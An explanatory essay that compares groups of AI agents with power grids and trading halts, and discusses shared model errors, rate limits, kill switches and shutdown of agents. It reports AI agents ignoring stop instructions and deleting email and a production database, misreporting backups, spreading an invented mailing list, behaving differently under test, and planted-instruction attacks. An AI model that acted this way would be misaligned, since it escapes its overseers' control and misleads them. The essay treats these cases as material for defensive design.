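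Some coverage made the Bank's plans sound firmer than they were, including the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Breeden, who did not announce any kill switches, said that simulations the Bank was working on with other central banks "can also explore" whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The simulations could also explore whether markets need new guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading.

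Both possible remedies have difficulties. An agent that held back from selling in a crisis to keep the market stable would lose its owner money whenever a rival's agent sold first, so owners would have little reason to give their agents this goal unless everyone had to. A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to tell which orders came from them. It would also stop any agents that were buying, and in the Flash Crash the market was short of buyers.

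It is uncertain whether agents would herd. In laboratory-style versions of classic herding experiments, language models relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do, though instructions to maximise profit could make them follow it. But agents that ignore one another can still act together if they share a model. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this possibility in November when he discussed traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. Measuring how much agents copy each other would not detect this kind of common-mode failure.

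The Bank of England's concern has grown since the summer. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. In a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46 per cent of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

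The simulations that Breeden mentioned are part of *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In the project, language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. Its stated aims include learning what makes the agents act alike and testing interventions.

Researchers could use such a market to measure the magnet effect in a way they can't in real markets. They could give the agents the same bad news three times: once with no halt, once with a halt the agents know about, and once with a halt they haven't been told about. If prices fell faster in the second run than in the third, the agents would be reacting to the expected stop. The third run might be hard to arrange, because models have probably read about trading halts in training and may expect one anyway. They may also behave differently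 if they suspect the market isn't real, and Breeden noted evidence that some models act differently in tests.

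## How far AI agents resemble grid controllers

Traders differ from grid controllers because they can anticipate a halt and act before it, and AI agents differ even more. AI agents share some of the properties that let grid controllers cause cascades, but they lack others that grid engineers' methods depend on.

### Shared models, shared mistakes

Several Michigan relays had the same overlong reach in 2003, so the same conditions tripped them all. Agents that run on similar language models could fail together too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard.

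When two models both answered a question wrongly on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An organisation that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expects.

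Shared errors weaken majority voting among models, just as a shared wrong setting weakens it among relays. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models outvoting the best one could explain part of that gap. But if 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 99.6 per cent of the time.

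Shared errors also make automatic checking less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A model that monitors agents may miss errors for the same reason.

### How errors pass from one agent to the next

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The same was true of grid relays in 2003, when many operated exactly as their owners had set them and the grid still collapsed.

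Their later report for the Australian government gives a hypothetical example. A contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent makes the usually correct assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a compulsory field for the airport would have prevented this.

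Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions and recorded the answer at every stage. These are some of the results for one set of exam questions, with the planner's error rate averaged over all its runs:

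| Planner | Executor | Critic | Planner wrong | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | 40% | 9% |
| Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | 7% | 6% |
| Gemini | Claude | GPT-4o | 7% | 8% |

Reid and colleagues cite this study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. That fits the chains with a strong planner, where the later agents made almost no difference. When the planner was weak, however, later agents removed more than three-quarters of its errors if they were different, stronger models, and a little under half if they were copies of it. The stronger models' ability probably explains much of that gap, since Gemini alone got only 8 per cent of these questions wrong.

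The errors that remained with a strong planner were probably on questions that all three models find difficult, as the work on correlated errors would predict. Multiple-choice tests also make correction unusually easy, because every agent sees the original question and can start again, whereas an agent in a real workflow may see only what the previous agent passed on.

Errors spread more easily when an agent argues for them. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment that placed one persuasive adversarial agent in a group debate. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30 per cent of the group shifted towards a false answer.

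### The mailing list that never existed

A false claim can take hold without an adversary. AI Digest, a non-profit project, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat. Each agent has its own computer and lasting memory. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event for 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. They ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

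According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that found the file then treated it as proof that the list was real.

All four agents searched for the list for four days, running two hours a day, or about eight hours in total. Several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. AI Digest writes that the agents finally gave up, but Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in.

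People had ample time in this case. They noticed the error, diagnosed it correctly and acted within the response window, but they only sent messages, and the agents carried on. Opening a circuit breaker, by contrast, works even if nearby relays receive incorrect data.

The closest parallel on the grid is the counter that kept some of Virginia's data centres disconnected until someone reset it by hand. The empty file and the agents' written memories similarly preserved the error, and telling the agents the truth changed neither the file nor the memories. Deleting the file and correcting the memories would probably have worked better.

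This is a single anecdote about models from 2025, and AI Digest found o3 much more prone to inventing things than the others. Newer models may abandon a false claim sooner. But the agents came from three companies, so mixing models did not stop the error from spreading.

### Actions that nobody can list

The search for harmful interactions on a grid begins with a list of controllers and their settings. Such a list is possible because each relay does very little. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out in a 2025 essay that older autonomous systems followed a known set of rules, whereas an agent based on a language model can respond differently to the same input. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) similarly distinguishes deterministic agents, such as a heating controller, from probabilistic ones.

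A designer can list an agent's tools, but not everything the agent might do with them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on a web-retrieval task and had used the board to communicate with one another. A designer listing their tools might have included web access without foreseeing that the agents could use it this way.

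Broad AI agents are hard to approve because a conventional risk assessment covers a defined set of activities, and Reid and colleagues describe the possible activities of a broad agent as "not enumerable". Many of these agents therefore never get past the trial stage. Organisations that do deploy them often narrow the permitted actions until an assessor can list them, which makes the agent more like a relay but less useful. How closely an agent resembles a grid controller is therefore partly a design choice.

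Agents also adapt to one another, so records of how they behave can go out of date even when the agents' owners change nothing. A relay's settings stay the same until somebody changes them, so an engineer's records go out of date only when equipment or the grid changes.

Some of the best real-world evidence of mutual adaptation comes from programs much simpler than language models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

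*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that should compete can collude. Relays have no goals, although their owners do, so only failed coordination has a close counterpart among them. A grid engineer would recognize two of the paper's seven risk factors. A small change in how agents are connected can greatly alter what the whole group does, and agents that respond to one another can create feedback loops.

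### No equivalent of frequency

Load shedding needs no central command because every substation can measure the same falling frequency. Groups of agents have no such signal.

In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) note that no single agent sees the whole system. They propose monitoring combined measures, such as resource use, coordination quality and departures from the plan. These could help, but somebody has to choose them, and they can look normal while the work goes wrong. During the search for the mailing list, for example, an activity display would have shown four busy agents exchanging messages and editing files.

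Some tasks have a measure of progress that is hard to fake. In the Fermat experiment, the number of steps Lean accepted was solid evidence of progress. Total spending is also a reliable number, though it doesn't show whether the agents are spending sensibly.

A single measurement can miss a problem on the grid, as it can in a group of agents. Frequency gave no useful warning of Spain's overvoltage in April 2025. Monitoring a group of agents is more like monitoring voltage than frequency, because it requires measurements at many points and someone who understands how conditions at those points affect one another.

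### One owner, several owners or no common authority

A further difference is that there may be no operator for the whole system. Which of Reid and colleagues' three kinds of governance applies depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Case | Example | Who can set limits for every agent | Nearest counterpart on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | A company's coding or help-desk agents | The owner | Equipment within one utility |
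| Several owners under agreed rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The marketplace or the owners jointly, as far as the agreement allows | Companies that follow NERC's standards |
| Open environment | Personal agents that deal with strangers' agents online | Nobody | None; data centres outside NERC's standards come closest |

The comparison with a grid works fairly well when all the agents have one owner. That owner is in one respect better placed than a grid operator, because it can see every agent's records, change every permission and stop the whole system.

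When several owners share a set of rules, each sees only its own agents' records unless the rules require more. Two agents may also mean different things by a word such as "deadline" or "authorised", even in a standard form. Control rooms had a similar problem in 2003, when FirstEnergy and its neighbours used different emergency limits for the Sammis-Star line. Power companies have had decades to develop common rules, whereas agreements between owners of agents are new.

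Open environments resemble a grid least, partly because some participants are hostile. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading the posts. Engineers who coordinate relays allow for a neighbouring relay that is faulty or badly set, but not for one being used to take control of their own.

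A company can enter an open environment without deciding to. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't govern. A design review that covered only the company's own agents would miss the customer's agent.

### Seconds per step, but many agents

A relay and breaker can clear a fault in about 0.05 seconds. In Barrak's tests, a single model typically took 0.7 to 15 seconds to answer a question, roughly 14 to 300 times as long. The slower three-agent chains took 20 to 25 seconds. Steps that involve searching or running software can take minutes.

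Slow steps can still add up to a fast cascade if each agent passes its output to several others. Suppose each affected agent sends an error to k new agents, and each recipient has a chance c of catching it. The average number of newly affected agents per affected agent is

R = k × (1 − c)

If each agent passes its output to two others (k = 2) and nobody catches the error, each affected agent spreads it to two more (R = 2). With 20 seconds between steps, a single error reaches 1,023 agents in nine steps, or three minutes. If recipients catch 60 per cent of errors, R falls to 0.8 and the error affects an average of five agents, including the first, before it dies out.

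This simple model treats the recipients' checks as independent. When agents run on the same AI model, they may all miss the same error, so the catch rate c could be high for careless mistakes and close to zero for convincing ones. An estimate based on the average catch rate in ordinary tests would then understate how far convincing errors can spread.

In most large groups of agents, the number of actions is likely to overwhelm human reviewers before the speed of those actions does. A person might have several minutes to stop a mistake, but first has to find it among thousands of ordinary actions.

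Speed matters more when a single action does the damage. Reid and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database. Agents can also write and start ordinary programs, which then run at machine speed, as Knight Capital's faulty router did.

### What tests of whole systems can show

In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation", although they would soon interact. Testing them together means running all the agents for many rounds in a closed environment, with the tools and connections they will have in use. Testers can then introduce faults. Reid and colleagues suggest making an agent unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result or returning contradictory answers from a tool, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

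Such tests are useful for comparing designs. Barrak ran each chain with a simple handoff between agents and again with a structured one that passed answers on in a consistent format. The structured handoff raised the score of a chain of three Claude agents from 61 to 98 per cent correct on programming questions, but made almost no difference on logic questions, so a result for one kind of work may not hold for another.

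Testing is much less effective at ruling out rare failures. After n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the results, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A thousand agents that each complete ten tasks a day would complete 10,000 a day, so even a system that passed this test could fail about once a day.

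Small tests can also miss behaviour that depends on the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. Xing and Lin warn that some behaviour appears only at scale, in a live simulation or after deployment. Agents may adapt to one another after the test ends, and some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test.

When several organisations are involved, none can assemble the whole system alone. SIPRI found in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact, and proposed neutral test environments. Until those exist, an organisation can build stand-ins for the other agents, perhaps from copies of its own. Copies are easy to make, but they probably share the original's blind spots and are unlikely to misunderstand it in the ways another organisation's agent would.

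Reid and colleagues' earlier report recommends increasing exposure in stages, from simulation to limited use, and comparing different kinds of evidence. If the failures seen in limited use differ from those in the simulation, the simulation is a poor basis for wider deployment, however many runs it included.

### Does the comparison mislead?

The best argument against the comparison is that disconnection can spread a failure on a grid but usually contains one among agents. Disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its power to neighbouring lines, which may then overload, whereas errors among agents spread through the connections between them. A designer who applied the grid's ride-through rule to agents, and kept a faulty one connected through a disturbance, could make the failure worse.

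This objection is right about errors, for which a computer virus is a better model than an overloaded line. But agents can overload one another. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance for an outside service. Each uses it freely, the allowance runs out early and every agent's work stalls. Stopping an agent can also add to the others' work if a coordinating program reassigns its tasks. A designer therefore needs to know whether stopping an agent would contain an error or shift a load, and in some systems it would do both.

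Another objection is that agents are more like employees than relays. Agents follow instructions in ordinary language, misunderstand colleagues and sometimes go along with a group that is wrong. Organisations already keep records, limit what each employee may do and require a second person to approve large payments. Reid and colleagues think many of these practices can be extended to agents. The comparison fails when agents act too fast for a manager to step in, when thousands of copies share one flaw, and when the threat of dismissal does not deter them. Grid engineers have more experience than managers with speed and identical faults, but they have no experience with deterring an agent.

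The comparison may also be premature. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents, apart from coding tools that start helper agents. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, which leaves little opportunity for a cascade. But the same consultations suggested that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Such agents would be connected unintentionally, as Virginia's reclosing controls and the data centres' counters were.

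## Limits and automatic stops for groups of AI agents

An organisation that runs hundreds of agents can't watch each of them, so it needs rules that slow or halt them without waiting for a person. Something other than the agents has to enforce those rules. Two incidents, each involving a single agent, show what can happen when the only stop is an instruction in the agent's conversation.

### Stops that were only instructions

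In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw to check an e-mail inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until Yue approved. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that this had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room, and the compressed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages in bulk.

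Yue's screenshot shows four messages to the agent between 6:00 and 6:03 PM. The first asked what it was doing, and the last was "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue stopped it by killing all the processes on that machine. Yue already knew what was wrong and that the agent had to be stopped, so the delay came from getting to a control that worked.

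The other incident happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform that builds software from plain-language requests. An agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. But the freeze existed only as text. SaaStr says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent still had full access to the live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database.

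Replit then separated the development database from the production database. According to Replit's *Development and production*, an agent's sessions now connect to the development database, so an ordinary session can't delete live records even if the agent ignores every instruction. SaaStr points out that this protects the data but doesn't enforce a code freeze.

### What to measure

Suppose a retailer has 200 customer-service agents that together issue 60 refunds a minute, averaging $40 each. A limit on the number of refunds would catch a fault that made the agents issue too many, but not one that made each refund ten times too large. At the usual pace, oversized refunds would cost $24,000 a minute, as much as issuing ten times too many. The retailer therefore needs to limit the total amount refunded as well as the number of refunds.

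A useful limit on deletions counts the records affected. One command can empty a whole database, so a limit on commands would not have helped SaaStr. A mail service that allowed the agent 50 deletions an hour would have capped Yue's loss at 50 messages, regardless of what the agent had forgotten.

Per-minute limits also miss slow losses. An agent that issues one wrong $40 refund a minute looks almost normal, but it costs $57,600 a day. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on cumulative consumption as well as on the rate of actions and the use of tools. The number of new agents also needs a limit, because each one may get its own allowance.

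### A limit for each agent and a limit for the group

One day a shared fault, perhaps a badly worded update to the agents' instructions, raises the retailer's refunds from 60 a minute to 600. If people take 25 minutes to notice, diagnose and stop it, the agents issue 15,000 refunds worth $600,000. About $60,000 of that would have been refunded anyway.

An automatic limit of 100 refunds a minute for the whole group would stop this fault in about 10 seconds, after $4,000. If the counter covers the previous 60 seconds, it already includes about 60 ordinary refunds when the fault begins, so it reaches 100 in under five seconds. A faster fault reaches the limit sooner but loses no more money, because the limit is on the number of refunds, whereas the loss grows with the fault's speed when people have to stop it.

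The $4,000 figure applies only if the payment system itself blocks the next refund. If the counter instead sends the agents a message to stop, each of the 200 may already have a refund in progress, and those refunds could add another $8,000.

The group limit would miss one faulty agent that issued 30 refunds a minute, because the total would be only about 90. That agent would give away $72,000 an hour. A limit of one refund a minute per agent catches it:

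| Situation | Refunds a minute without limits | Group limit of 100 | Limit of one per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents issue three a minute | 600 | Stops the group in about 10 seconds | Holds the total to 200 |
| One agent issues 30 a minute | About 90 | Does nothing | Holds that agent to one |
| One agent issues 100 a minute | About 160 | Stops all 200 agents | Holds that agent to one |
| Each refund is ten times too large | 60 | Does nothing | Does almost nothing |
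| Genuine demand doubles | 120 | Stops the group by mistake | Delays some refunds |

Both limits are needed. The shared fault would still cost $8,000 a minute with only the per-agent limit, and if there were only a group limit, one very fast agent would trip it and stop the other 199. As in relay coordination, the limit nearest the fault should act first.

The per-agent limit should delay refunds before it pauses the agent. An agent averages 0.3 refunds a minute, but customers arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, about seven of the 200 agents will have two or more refunds to issue in any given minute. A rule that paused an agent at its second refund in a minute would pause about seven healthy agents every minute. Queuing the second refund instead adds only about 13 seconds to the average refund. A second rule can pause any agent that stays at its limit for 15 minutes, by which time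 it will have issued at most 15 refunds, or $600.

### False stops on a busy day

After a product recall, genuine refunds might double to 120 a minute. The group limit would then halt every agent within a minute, although nothing was wrong. If staff took 15 minutes to check and restart them, 1,800 customers would be waiting.

Suppose each delay costs the retailer $2 in extra support and lost goodwill. The false stop then costs $3,600, while a true one prevents about $540,000 in wrong refunds. The limit is worth having if at least one stop in 150 is true. This favours a strict limit for refunds, but a false stop would do far more harm if the agents were directing ambulances.

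False stops can be frequent even when average demand is below the limit. If the limit is 100, random variation will almost never push the total over it on an ordinary day, when demand averages 60, but will do so in roughly one minute out of seven on a day that averages 90. Staff who see that many false stops will probably raise the limit or switch it off.

A better signal would compare refunds with customer requests. If 300 customers normally write in each minute and 60 get refunds, the ratio is one in five. On the busy day it would still be one in five, with 120 refunds for 600 requests. The shared fault would produce 600 refunds for 300 requests, perhaps because the agents were paying people twice. But the ratio could look normal if the agents refunded anyone who asked and other customers heard about it. The retailer should also set a fixed limit on refunds per minute, well above any real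 peak. A limit of 300 a minute would stop the shared fault after about 30 seconds, with about $12,000 refunded.

### Slowing, pausing, withdrawing permissions or ending

| Action | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Makes actions above the limit wait | Agents that may still be making the error, at a lower rate |
| Pause | Halts the agents but keeps their memory | A growing queue and some half-finished steps |
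| Withdraw a permission | Makes the payment system reject the agents' refunds | Agents that can still do other work |
| End | Shuts the agents' processes down | Whatever they changed; their working memory is lost unless something saved it |

Slowing the agents gives people more time to respond. If the payment system limits the faulty group to 100 refunds a minute, the loss falls from $24,000 a minute to $4,000. If people take 25 minutes to respond, the total loss is then $100,000 instead of $600,000. This limit is a reasonable first step when a busy day may explain the refunds, but it is costly when the agents are clearly at fault.

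Pausing an agent preserves evidence and lets healthy work continue later, but the agent may resume with the memory that caused the problem. Yue's agent would still have lacked the instruction to wait. Ending an agent avoids this, but a new agent may repeat steps that the old one had finished and not recorded. If an agent is ended after sending a refund but before recording it, its replacement may send the refund again. If every refund has a unique reference number, the payment system can reject the duplicate.

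Withdrawing a permission works even if nobody knows where every agent is running, but the payment system must check the permission at each refund, not only when the task starts. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new one. An agent that loses a permission may also look for another way to complete its task, so the retailer would need to block store credit and gift cards as well as refunds.

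### Stopping agents that other agents started

Many agents can start other agents, often called sub-agents, to do part of a task. If someone shuts down the first agent, its sub-agents may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend "recursive shutdown", in which each agent that is shutting down signals its own sub-agents to do the same.

If a stop signal reaches only 99 per cent of 1,000 sub-agents, ten keep running. An expiry time stops these too, because each agent's permission ends after a set period unless the system renews it. With a ten-minute expiry and a limit of one refund a minute per agent, the ten could issue at most 100 more refunds, or $4,000 if each refund is capped at $40.

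The number of agents needs a cap because helpers multiply quickly. If each agent starts three helpers, and each of those starts three more, five rounds turn one agent into 364. Helpers can also defeat a per-agent limit. An agent limited to one refund a minute could start 50 helpers and issue 50 a minute through them, so helpers should share the allowance of the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that an agent should pass on only narrower permissions than its own.

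These limits and stops depend on good records. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a commentary by meelod that compares AI agents with automated trading, argues that a shutdown plan has to cover where an agent is running, which tools and credentials it has, what it has already changed, and which other systems someone has to freeze or reverse.

### Undoing the work and starting again

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that people can restore. SaaStr recovered its data this way, although the agent had wrongly reported that no earlier version survived. The people deciding what to do after a stop therefore need information about backups that doesn't come from the agent. Replit now offers checkpoints for the development database and lets users restore the live one to a chosen moment, up to seven days back on its Core plan (Replit's *Data recovery*).

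Restoring a database also removes genuine changes made after the checkpoint, and it can't bring back money that has left the account. A waiting period protects payments better. Reid and colleagues recommend "clearance periods", during which someone can still cancel a transaction. If the retailer held every refund for an hour, staff who stopped the fault after 25 minutes could still cancel all the wrong refunds. But they would have to pick out the genuine ones, about 1,500 among 15,000, and every customer would wait an hour longer on ordinary days.

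Whether the agents may restart by themselves depends on what went wrong. If a service was overloaded, an automatic restart attempt after a minute does little harm. If the agents were issuing wrong refunds, each attempt would cost another $4,000, or about $85,000 over 25 minutes. In that case, a named person should find the cause, without relying on the agents' account of it, and then decide whether to restart them.

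The queue that builds up during a stop can trigger another. After a half-hour pause, 1,800 ordinary refunds would be waiting, and 200 agents working through them at full speed would immediately exceed the limit of 100 a minute. Restarting a few agents first would show whether the fault has gone. If the retailer then held the group to 90 refunds a minute while new ones arrived at 60 a minute, the queue would clear in an hour.

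### Circuit breakers in software

Programmers have for years used a related device called a circuit breaker. It sits between a program and a service the program relies on, and counts recent failures. When the failures exceed a threshold, it stops forwarding requests and immediately returns an error. The IEEE Computer Society gives the example of cutting off a service when more than ten per cent of requests to it fail. The software version combines the jobs of two grid devices, the relay that detects a fault and the breaker that opens the circuit.

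A standard software circuit breaker would not have protected the retailer, because it responds to failed requests, and the wrong refunds all went through.

A circuit breaker also has trouble with partial failures. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a database that stores customers on separate machines by the first letter of their names. If the machine for A to H is overloaded, the breaker either doesn't trip, which does nothing to relieve that machine, or trips and also shuts out customers named Jane and Tracy, whose machines are fine. Brooker concludes that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones.

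Another weakness is that circuit breakers can trip too early when each agent in a large group judges a service only from its own requests. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker simulated 100 programs that worked this way. Their breakers, which blocked only retries, began to trip at about half the failure rate implied by their setting, because some programs had by chance seen a run of failures. Spreading the same number of requests over 1,000 programs made this worse. A shared count would be more accurate, but Brooker warns that it makes the system considerably more complex.

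### How retries keep a failure going

Programs usually resend a request when it fails. This helps with a brief fault but makes an overload worse. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally gets 80. A short fault makes nearly all of them fail, and each program tries three more times, so the load rises to about 320 a second. When the fault clears, the load is still more than three times what the service can handle. If the service works so slowly that most requests time out, the retries continue and it stays overloaded.

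In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 metastable failures, which continue after their original trigger is gone. They found 21 in public incident reports and one at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public ones, and the most common duration was four to ten hours. Engineers deliberately reduced the load in over 55 per cent of cases, but that figure is weaker evidence than it seems because Huang and colleagues used load reduction as one of the signs when searching for such failures.

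A retry budget is a simple remedy. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) describes one in Finagle, a software library from Twitter, which by default allows retries for 20 per cent of requests plus a minimum of ten a second. With the 20 per cent alone, the load in the example would reach 96 requests a second, which the service can handle. But each program gets its own minimum, so 200 agents with separate budgets could make up to 2,000 retries a second from the minimums alone. A group of agents therefore needs a shared budget.

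Agents may add retries in several places. If an agent, its tool software and the service behind the tool each make up to four attempts, one task can produce 64 requests. An agent may also reword a failed request or try another tool, and a counter that tracks only identical requests would miss these retries.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Ordinary programs can also conflict with one another while each does its job. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that involved no AI agents. It began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

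Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, a database. One program regularly wrote plans for DynamoDB's entries in the internet's address directory, and three copies of another program applied them. One copy fell far behind and overwrote a new plan with an old one. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newer one but did not check again, like the purchasing agent that checked its spending limit only once. Another copy, cleaning up, then deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB's main address blank. The programs could not repair this, and people restored the entries after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

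The recovery caused the rest of the outage. Amazon's servers hold registrations that must be renewed every few minutes, and these had been expiring because renewal depended on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers tried to register at once that their attempts timed out and were queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying other remedies, engineers began at 4:14 AM to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that managed the registrations. All the servers were registered again by 5:28 AM, about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

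Expiry times for agents carry the same risk. If the system that renews permissions fails for longer than the expiry time, every healthy agent stops, and they may all request renewal at once when the system recovers. Staggering the renewals and testing a restart of the whole group would help.

Later that morning, an automatic safety check made things worse by taking working equipment out of service. It tested new servers before their network connections were ready and wrongly marked them as faulty. Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36.

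AWS then announced two new limits. A "velocity control" would cap how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers, can remove after failed checks. Another system would accept new work more slowly as its queue grew. The velocity control limits an automatic stop, and a group of agents could use something similar, since a faulty monitor might end all 200 one after another. If the monitor flags more than, say, 20 agents in a minute, the system could pause the group instead of ending it. A pause would contain a real shared fault and still be easy to reverse.

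### Evidence that such stops work for AI agents

Automatic protections have a good record in ordinary software. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by Amazon employees, judges them effective against the vast majority of failures in public cloud services. But AI agents, unlike ordinary software, might look for ways around a limit.

There is much less evidence from AI agents. Yue's experience shows that killing an agent's processes can work when a message does not, but it involved one agent on one known computer. Replit's separation of databases should prevent a repeat of the SaaStr deletion, but this is based on a description of the design rather than on its performance. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents spent days looking for a mailing list that one model had invented. The operators eventually banned that model. Reid and colleagues count the ban as a real remedy, but it came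 after months of false information.

None of these cases tested an automatic limit on a whole group. Reid and colleagues recommend such limits largely by analogy with financial markets, and say that choosing the thresholds is "non-trivial". An organisation can get better evidence by giving its own agents a shared fault in a closed test environment. It could count the wrong actions before the stop, the sub-agents still running afterwards, and the duplicates after the restart. Repeating the test with agents that know the limit would show whether they rush towards it, as some traders do before a halt. Since agents that share a model tend to share errors, the test should use the same mix of models as the real group.

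### When nobody can stop every agent

If 50 retailers use the same payment company and each allows its agents 100 refunds a minute, together they can issue 5,000 a minute without any retailer exceeding its limit. Only the payment company sees the total. Reid and colleagues therefore want whoever runs a shared platform to enforce quotas, and to slow and eventually pause activity as the total rises. They doubt that voluntary restraint can work where agents compete for a shared resource, because an owner who restrains its agents is at a disadvantage to owners who don't.

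They also want the triggers hidden from participants, so that agents can't game them. Secrecy has the same drawback here as it does with trading halts. A platform could therefore publish each owner's quota, since nobody gains by racing to reach it, and hide only the trigger for the whole group.

Stopping an agent is also less effective when the agent it deals with belongs to someone else. If it has already placed an order, the supplier may have shipped the goods, and the buyer can only ask for a cancellation or start a dispute. A clearance period in the shared rules would let either side withdraw before an order becomes final.

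Even counting agents is hard on the open internet. Reid and colleagues report that researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A limit of one action a minute per agent would therefore allow the average owner 88 actions a minute. Limits per owner would be fairer, but they need a trusted way to link agents to owners, and no widely accepted one exists. Withdrawing an agent's credentials is also unreliable without a central authority to notify everyone. Current systems instead rely on credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents.

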